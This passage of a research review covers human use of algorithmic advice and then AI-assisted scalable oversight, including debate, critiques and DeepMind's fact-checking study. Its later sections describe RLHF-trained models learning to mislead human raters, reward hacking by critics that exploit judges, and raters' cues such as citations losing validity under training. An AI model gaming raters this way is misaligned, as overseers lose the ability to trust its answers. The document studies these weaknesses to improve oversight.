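Experts often refuse to use such a rule. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* notes that decision makers are more willing to use a fixed rule if they keep some autonomy, but that researchers knew little about how different kinds of autonomy affect accuracy. Experts may refuse partly because they worry about their reputation. *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) examines how autonomy affects the way decision makers expect stakeholders to see them.

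One compromise is to let people change the model's output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did. Both groups made more accurate forecasts than the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts.

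In the second study, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

*Results of the second study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.*

A tight limit on how far people can adjust a model's forecasts makes bad adjustments almost harmless. If the adjustments are unrelated to the model's errors, a limit of 2 percentiles can add at most 2² = 4 to the average squared error. The model's own average squared error is at least 17.5², or 306, so the increase is at most about 1%. A limit of 10 percentiles could add up to 100, or about a third. A third study found that people who had worked under a limit forecast better in the next round than those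 who had adjusted freely.

The gain in these experiments came from persuading people to use the model, not from their adjustments. A company that can adopt the model's forecasts outright doesn't need to let people adjust them. Limiting the size of adjustments also blocks the most valuable corrections, because a real broken-leg case calls for a large change. For those cases, it makes more sense to limit how many forecasts people can overrule than how far they can move each one. In a supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were also insensitive to the number of forecasts they could overrule, so allowing a few might be enough to persuade them to use the model.

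### Simplified signals

Other remedies still give people advice before they decide, but try to correct how they use it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, did this by making the advice less detailed. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or refuse real past applications. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order, and earned a bonus for every correct one. The AI's score was its estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time.

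| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

*Results from Dreyfuss and Hoong. Following the AI every time would have given 82%, and approving every loan 66%.*

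The signal at 50% helped because the specialists gave the AI too little weight. Someone inclined to refuse a loan may dismiss a score of 55%. But "above 50%" also covers applicants with scores of 90%, so it gives a stronger reason to approve. The signal therefore pushes borderline cases towards the decision the AI alone would make. A threshold other than 50% pushes some of them away from that decision, which may be why the other two signals did no better than the full score. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the signal at 50% than with the full score.

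This is good evidence against underreliance, but it doesn't show better selective reliance. The AI had used everything in the application, so the specialists had nothing to add and the best policy was to follow it every time. Someone with private information would need to know whether the AI's estimate was 55% or 95% before deciding whether to overrule it, and the simplified signal hides this. In Li and Steyvers's dot-motion task, people gained a lot from seeing an AI's confidence, but they could contribute something of their own and received feedback after every trial.

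### Making people think first, and teaching them

Reflection prompts aim instead to stop people from accepting advice too easily. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called them cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and reported that they can reduce overreliance on AI. One version requires people to answer before they see the advice.

Such prompts can also make people reject good advice. In the earlier example, the AI could correct the human in 24% of cases and mislead them in 14%. To avoid lowering accuracy there, a prompt that makes people more sceptical must reduce their acceptance of wrong advice by at least 1.7 percentage points for every point it reduces their acceptance of right advice. If both fell by 10 points, accuracy would drop from 77.8% to 76.8%. The dermatologists who adopted only 10% of the AI's useful corrections had given their own answer first, and more reflection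 probably would not have helped them.

Anchoring on the AI can help when the AI is the better judge. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own stayed closer to it and avoided very large errors. Changing the order in which the loan specialists saw the application and the AI's signal made no systematic difference, and neither did asking them early for a first estimate, though only about a tenth of the cases tested each change.

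Training has a mixed record. Lens model studies suggest that people learn most from information about the task itself, and Seong and Bisantz found that similar information about an automated aid helped people compensate for its faults. But according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, most research on training against biases finds that it has to be extensive to work and rarely carries over to other subjects. The specialists in their study knew the overall repayment rate, their own score on ten practice cases, and how the AI's scores differed between people who repaid and people who didn't. They could look this up at any time, but even when they saw the AI's full score, they finished 12 points below the AI.

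### Explanations

Almost all of the benefit of explained AI advice seems to come from the AI's answer, although explanations should in theory improve selective reliance, because a bad reason can expose a bad answer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine papers. People with explained advice did better than people with no AI by 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79), but better than people who saw the AI's answer alone by only 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30).

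The second comparison is based on only 11 results, which varied widely, and some of the "explanations" were just confidence scores. A particular kind of explanation might still help with a particular task.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a promising kind of AI model. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can name, such as a bird's striped chest, and then predicts from those features alone. Users can see which features it detected, correct them and watch the prediction change. In two experiments, a total of 705 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two species of sparrow. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on 80% of them.

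| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and detected features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features that users could correct | 83% | 83% |

*Share of correct answers, from Bogani and colleagues.*

The differences between the three kinds of AI support are not significant, but some results suggest that people who saw the features relied on the AI more selectively. On emails that the AI got wrong, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. In the bird task, people changed 33% of wrongly detected features but only 5% of correctly detected ones. About a third of the people who could correct features never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, but those who remained may simply have been more careful. Excluding such people from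 the email results made no difference.

Another way to combine judgments mechanically is to have the person correct features that the AI misread. The model then applies the same weights as before. Bogani and colleagues suggest that this works best when the task is hard for people but the features are easy to recognise. Corrections take the user's time, and developers need labelled features for training. Participants who used the corrections were slightly less likely to think that the AI could beat a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

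### When to let the AI decide or withhold its advice

The loan specialists did not come close to the AI's 82% accuracy in any condition. Letting the AI decide would have produced about 80 more correct decisions per 1,000 than giving specialists the best simplified signal. When people are clearly less accurate than the AI and have no information that it lacks, any remedy that leaves each decision to them only reduces how much accuracy is lost compared with letting the AI decide.

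Where people have something to add, an organisation can divide the cases. The AI decides those where its confidence is higher than a person's expected accuracy, and a person decides the rest without advice. This turns the ideal policy in Li and Steyvers's model into a fixed rule, so nobody has to judge when to trust the AI. It works only if people are reasonably accurate on the cases that are hard for the AI.

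Withholding advice is better when the AI is weak and mostly repeats evidence the judge already has, because a judge who counts that evidence twice will do worse with the advice than without it. It is also better when an organisation plans to average many people's judgments and wants their errors to stay independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that predictions made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure, so a hospital could show only the confident ones. Radiologists might then treat a missing prediction as information, and a trial would have to check whether they do.

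### The case for keeping human discretion

Besides average accuracy, there are legal and ethical reasons to have a person decide. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way that an algorithm can't, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. US mortgage lenders, for example, remain liable for loans that break the rules even when an automated system recommended approval, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, who add that an opaque algorithm makes it harder to defend a refusal against a charge of discrimination.

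People can be accountable for decisions without having discretion in every case. A lender, for example, can answer for a rule that it chose, tested and monitors. The confirmation tree is a compromise between discretion in every case and a fixed rule, because at least one person has always reached the final answer independently. This is a stronger form of approval than having someone sign off on advice they have already seen.

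Rare but severe failures are a better argument for human discretion. Suppose human control adds 20 ordinary errors per 1,000 cases and prevents one severe error. That is worthwhile if the severe error does more than 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Severe errors are harder to measure, though. An organisation can count ordinary errors within weeks, but at this rate it would need about 10,000 cases to see ten severe ones.

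The procedure with the best average accuracy may also be a poor way to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, advised people who had the right answer kept it far more often than tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer. An organisation that is mainly worried about such mistakes might prefer ordinary advice, or might send certain dangerous kinds of case to a second person even when the first agrees with the AI. It can also lower the threshold at which the AI reports a possible cancer, so that more doubtful scans become disputes.

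Conditions can also change. Dreyfuss and Hoong's AI learned only from applicants the lender had approved, because only they had a repayment record. If the lender started accepting other kinds of applicant, the 82% figure might no longer hold. Loan specialists might notice the problem before the repayment data showed it, but only if they still knew how to judge an application. *Beyond AI advice* cites an observational study that raised concern about endoscopists losing skill after working with AI, although the long-term effects remain unclear.

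Having people judge some cases without help keeps them in practice and gives early warning if the AI becomes less accurate. In the example of 1,000 scans, radiologists and the AI disagree on 26% when the AI is right 90% of the time. If a new scanner reduced the AI's accuracy to 70% and left the radiologists' unchanged, disagreement would rise to 38%, and the hospital could see the increase before it knew the correct diagnoses.

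## What this predicts for people who oversee AI with AI help

Developers rely on human ratings to help train a model, test it before release and monitor it afterwards, but raters struggle once the AI does work that they couldn't do themselves. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Many of these methods give the person help from another AI, so they depend on people using AI advice well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation might lead raters to defer to the AI every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a human involved.

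### The overseer as a judge

Suppose a programmer has to decide whether some code that an AI wrote is correct. The programmer is the judge, like the radiologist reading a scan, and another AI that helps is the adviser. The criterion is whether the code does its job. The cues are the code, the results of any tests the programmer runs, and the adviser's help, which might be a critique listing possible faults, a debate in which two models argue for opposite answers, or a confidence score.

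Unlike the scan, the code itself comes from an AI, and the critic may be closely related to the model that wrote it. The programmer may also never find out whether the code was correct, since people most need this kind of help when nobody can easily check the answer.

The research on human judgment suggests four predictions. They are inferences from studies of doctors, forecasters and others, not findings about oversight.

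- A critic related to the judged model will add little new evidence, because models tend to make the same mistakes.
- Extra critiques will raise confidence faster than accuracy, as extra information did for the horse-race handicappers.
- People who never learn which answers were right will not learn how much weight critiques deserve.
- As models become more accurate than the people judging them, human overrides will cost more accuracy.

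The prediction about overrides follows partly from arithmetic. If a person overrides a model on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the overrides are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the average net loss is 50 correct answers when the model is right 75% of the time. The loss rises to 90 when the model is right 95% of the time. People can avoid this loss only by getting better at spotting the model's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

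### Early experiments with critiques and debates

The first experiments gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models became better critics but also produced work that was harder to critique. This left it unclear whether critics would keep pace with the models they checked. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. It did better than individual humans, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

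Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

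These results fit the overlap model. A debater who has read the hidden text can give the judge new evidence, but one who has read only what the judge has read mostly adds another opinion.

### DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of AI help for human overseers. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online whether individual sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini, 1,918 in all, were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

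The help came from another Gemini model, which the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

The AI checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its own runs disagreed enough to put its confidence at 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%, better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off and measured the result on the same sentences, so the gain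 might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether AI could help people do even better on the difficult sentences. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the checker's output, and a tenth group saw none of it.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
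| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | 45%* |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | – | – |

*Accuracy of individual raters, from Jain and colleagues. The asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. A dash marks a figure not given in the text.*

Verdicts made raters follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Raters' accuracy rose by about 15 points where the AI was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong. Quotations also raised accuracy where the AI was right, without lowering it where the AI was wrong. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not stop them from following wrong verdicts.

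The overlap model offers an explanation. Quotations show raters the new evidence directly, while a verdict blends it with evidence they already have.

But the advantage of quotations is only moderately supported. The improvement over no help was significant (p = .023), but it was one of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. Quotations also did not do significantly better than the full output with reasoning and verdicts.

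In a larger follow-up, a majority vote of raters who had quotations was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining their answers with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Many of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain.

A third wave made that more likely. Raters from the same pool had more practice at checking facts by then, and without help they were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still worked. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations.

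With practice, raters may have become good enough at searching to find the same evidence as the checker, which would have increased the overlap between them. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target". In this study, the benefit of choosing which sentences people should judge lasted longer than the benefit of helping them judge.

### Whether a related critic can add evidence

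The checker was a Gemini model judging Gemini's text, so we would have expected it to help little, given the prediction about related critics. But it helped less practised raters more than that prediction suggested. The checker could search the web, and a quotation from a reliable website is useful whichever model finds it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested help that came with no outside evidence. They asked 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, which they knew were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

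The list did not help. People answered 73% of questions correctly with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone answered 75% correctly. This fits the prediction that a related critic adds little, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could not detect its own mistakes. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so the list may have been poor. A better test would give people critiques from related and unrelated models of equal accuracy, but none of these experiments did that.

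Advocates of critique and debate have a good reply to this prediction. A critique can point to evidence the person can check, which adds a valid cue instead of another opinion. If a critic reports that a function fails on an empty list, the programmer can test that directly. The programmer doesn't need to trust the critic or know how the critic's errors relate to those of the model that wrote the code.

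Shared blind spots still limit which faults the critic finds. Suppose 20 of every 100 programs are wrong. If the critic finds a real failure in half of the wrong ones, and the programmer confirms each failure, 10 of the remaining 90 programs are wrong, or 11%. If the critic shares most of the other model's blind spots and finds a failure in only two of the 20, 18 of the remaining 98 are wrong, or 18%. Every confirmed fault is real in both cases, but finding no fault is much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the critic is closely related to the other model.

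The reply also assumes that judging a critique is easier than answering the question. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives some support for this. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95% of verdicts about critiques. GPT-5.4 is the stronger model but can still be wrong, and agreement could also be high because most critiques deserved the same verdict. The judges were AI models, so the result doesn't show that people would find critiques equally easy to judge.

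### Debates with human judges since 2025

Two recent experiments found that debate improved human judgment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer. The person's accuracy then rose by about one percentage point when the AI agreed with their initial belief and fell by about four when it disagreed.

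Carro and colleagues tested judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate looks larger than it is. Although the researchers roughly balanced participants' true and false beliefs about the topics, this group started at 41% accuracy, below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that only made people doubt their beliefs and guess would have raised accuracy to 50%, which is about half of the improvement. Other participants read a debate before discussing it in a group, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion. That increase was not significant after correction for multiple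 tests, but a shift to guessing can't explain it, so debate probably did give people some useful evidence.

Even so, the judges remained far less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, which was right 93% of the time on the same questions before it read any debate. People did better with debate than in their first answers, but they fell far short of complementarity. Advocates of debate could fairly reply that it is meant for overseeing an AI whose answers we can't take on trust, so simply using an AI's answer may not be an option.

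The comparison with a single adviser also gives debate an advantage. Carro and colleagues made the adviser argue for the false statement half of the time, so anyone who always followed it would have been right only half of the time. Ordinary assistants argue for the answer they calculate to be best, which is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten this kind of advice from a modern frontier model. DeepMind's quotations did beat a verdict shown with a confidence score, but only on sentences where the AI was unsure.

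### Confidence in wrong answers

No experiment here varied the number of critiques and measured both confidence and accuracy, so none directly tested the prediction that extra critiques raise confidence faster than accuracy. The nearest evidence comes from the two studies by Recchia and colleagues.

In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still became more confident in the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's original answers.

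Half of these participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not reliably better, and their final probabilities were worse by Brier score (.376 against .329). More scepticism helped them catch errors but also made them less sure of a model that was usually right.

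In the second study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

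Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable, though. Suppose every claim in the argument for a right answer is true, and each claim in the argument for a wrong answer has a 90% chance of being true. Someone who starts with 75% confidence in an answer and confirms five claims in the argument for it should end with 84% confidence, even if the answer is wrong. To show bias, researchers would need to compare how confident people were with how confident the evidence they found should have made them. It is clearer that the AI's advice added little. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right on 73% of questions, about the same as those who saw one.

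Confidence can still be useful to whoever collects the judgments. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read debates were right in 61% of all their answers, and in 75% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of answers were that confident. An organisation could accept those answers and check the rest further, but it should still expect a quarter of the accepted answers to be wrong.

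### Learning how much weight a critique deserves

The prediction about learning also needs a better test. Jain and colleagues describe no feedback on individual sentences during the main task, yet unaided raters improved between waves, which shows that people can get better at the work without being told the answers. But this isn't evidence that they learned how much to trust the AI, and the practised raters still did worse when they saw its full output. The raters had also worked on other fact-checking tasks, and the least able may have dropped out, either of which could explain some of the improvement.

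In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from experience how useful debates were. An informative experiment would have people judge many answers with help from the same critic, and tell only some people which answers were right. It could then test everyone on new answers without feedback, including some the critic was wrong about.

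Feedback will become harder to provide as AI improves. Jain and colleagues point out that researchers need experts to supply correct answers, which gets more difficult as models approach or surpass the experts. An organisation could measure a critic's accuracy on questions with known answers and tell overseers how reliable it is on each type of question. This is the kind of information that helped most in the lens model studies. But those measurements may not hold for questions people can't check.

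Overseers could also learn how the judged model uses evidence. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used a version of the lens model to estimate how much weight language models gave to different facts when making decisions. In consumer credit decisions, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 53% and 48%. An overseer who saw only the accuracy scores would miss this difference. In the aircraft identification experiment, similar information about automated aids helped people compensate for the aids' faults, so it may be worth testing whether it helps overseers too.

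### When the AI is better than its overseer

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended DeepMind's approach to nine sets of questions, covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people without special expertise provided the human judgments.

In the main comparison, the AI was right on 68.9% of questions and a majority vote of people on 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence gave 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even perfect choices between them would have given only about 78%. The study had little chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain, so it can't show whether the gain was real.

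Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues regard this as evidence of overreliance. But participants did no worse with help on the questions the AI got wrong, so the result is better evidence that the help failed to teach them to catch mistakes than that it misled them.

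Detecting deception is the part of this work closest to the worst-case worry about oversight. On that task, the AI's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it could not show which cases people should judge. Breaking the task into smaller questions did not help either. The AI's questions covered the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. In some cases, people and the AI seemed to notice different things, including social manipulation for people and technical threats for the AI, so better ways of dividing the work might find more complementarity.

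In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did worse on factual questions if they continued the conversation beyond one turn. Much of the original improvement could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. If so, it depended on people knowing things that the model didn't, which is an advantage they are losing, and didn't require them to recognise a bad argument.

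These results mostly support the prediction about overrides. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people finished below the model's accuracy, and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, giving people every decision would have lost 19 points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen AI became stronger. But DeepMind's raters improved accuracy when they judged only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. The loss can therefore be avoided as long as people are still better on some cases and the AI's confidence can identify those cases. To measure how the loss from overrides changes, researchers would have to ask the same people to oversee successive generations of AI on the same questions.

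### Cues that change under training

An important difference from medicine is that training can change an AI's answers to please the people who rate them, whereas a fracture's appearance doesn't depend on what radiologists prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Whatever raters reward will become more common, whether or not it improves the answers.

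Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right. The right answers cite a relevant source 80% of the time and the wrong ones 20% of the time. Of the 56 answers with a source, 48 are right, or 86%, so a rater has good reason to approve them. Training then teaches the model to cite sources in wrong answers as often as in right ones. Now 80 answers have a source and 48 of those are right, or 60%, the same share as among all 100 answers. A rater who still approves every answer with a source will approve 32 wrong answers instead of 8.

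In lens model terms, the cue is still linked to the judgment as strongly as before, but it is no longer linked to the criterion. Task predictability (R_e) falls because the cues now contain less information about the criterion. Matching (G) can fall too, because the best weight on citations is now zero and the rater still uses them. The rater becomes less accurate without changing how they judge, and their past experience with the cue is now misleading.

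Measuring what raters reward is therefore important. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the lens model to study 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The 1,396 participants first said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety, and then rated several models' responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt kept differences between prompts from distorting the estimated weight of each quality.

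Ratings were related at least as strongly to length, formatting and the language of refusals as to the text features the researchers designed to represent the seven qualities. People who said they valued a quality tended to prefer models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on the text feature meant to represent it. General statements about what people value may therefore be a poor guide to which concrete features training will encourage. Specific requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

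The study measures only the judges' side of the lens model. It has no independent measure of which responses were best, so it can't show whether people gave length too much weight, since longer responses might be more complete. Correcting each person's weights would also be difficult, because participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to estimate those weights well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. It compared small language models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. With one of the two reward systems for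 the reading task, people approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards.

Those figures are strong evidence of falling cue validity only if the training was sound, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that it was in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The size of the effect under ordinary training remains uncertain, and the 24-point increase in approval of wrong answers is not a reliable estimate of it.

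Training could also weaken the help that overseers receive. A critic or debater rewarded for convincing a judge can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in training where the feedback came from an AI judge instead of people. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the first replied before the judge decided. Debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. However, in their review of this work, Carro and colleagues say that preventing models from exploiting the judge is still an unsolved problem.

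The experiments with human judges can't settle how large this risk is. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to argue for a side but didn't train them against the people who judged them. The DeepMind researchers did select the checker's output partly by its score from a model of human preferences, which may have made some wrong verdicts more persuasive. Developers could monitor the problem after each round of training by testing how well citations, critiques and other cues still predict the truth on new questions with known answers.
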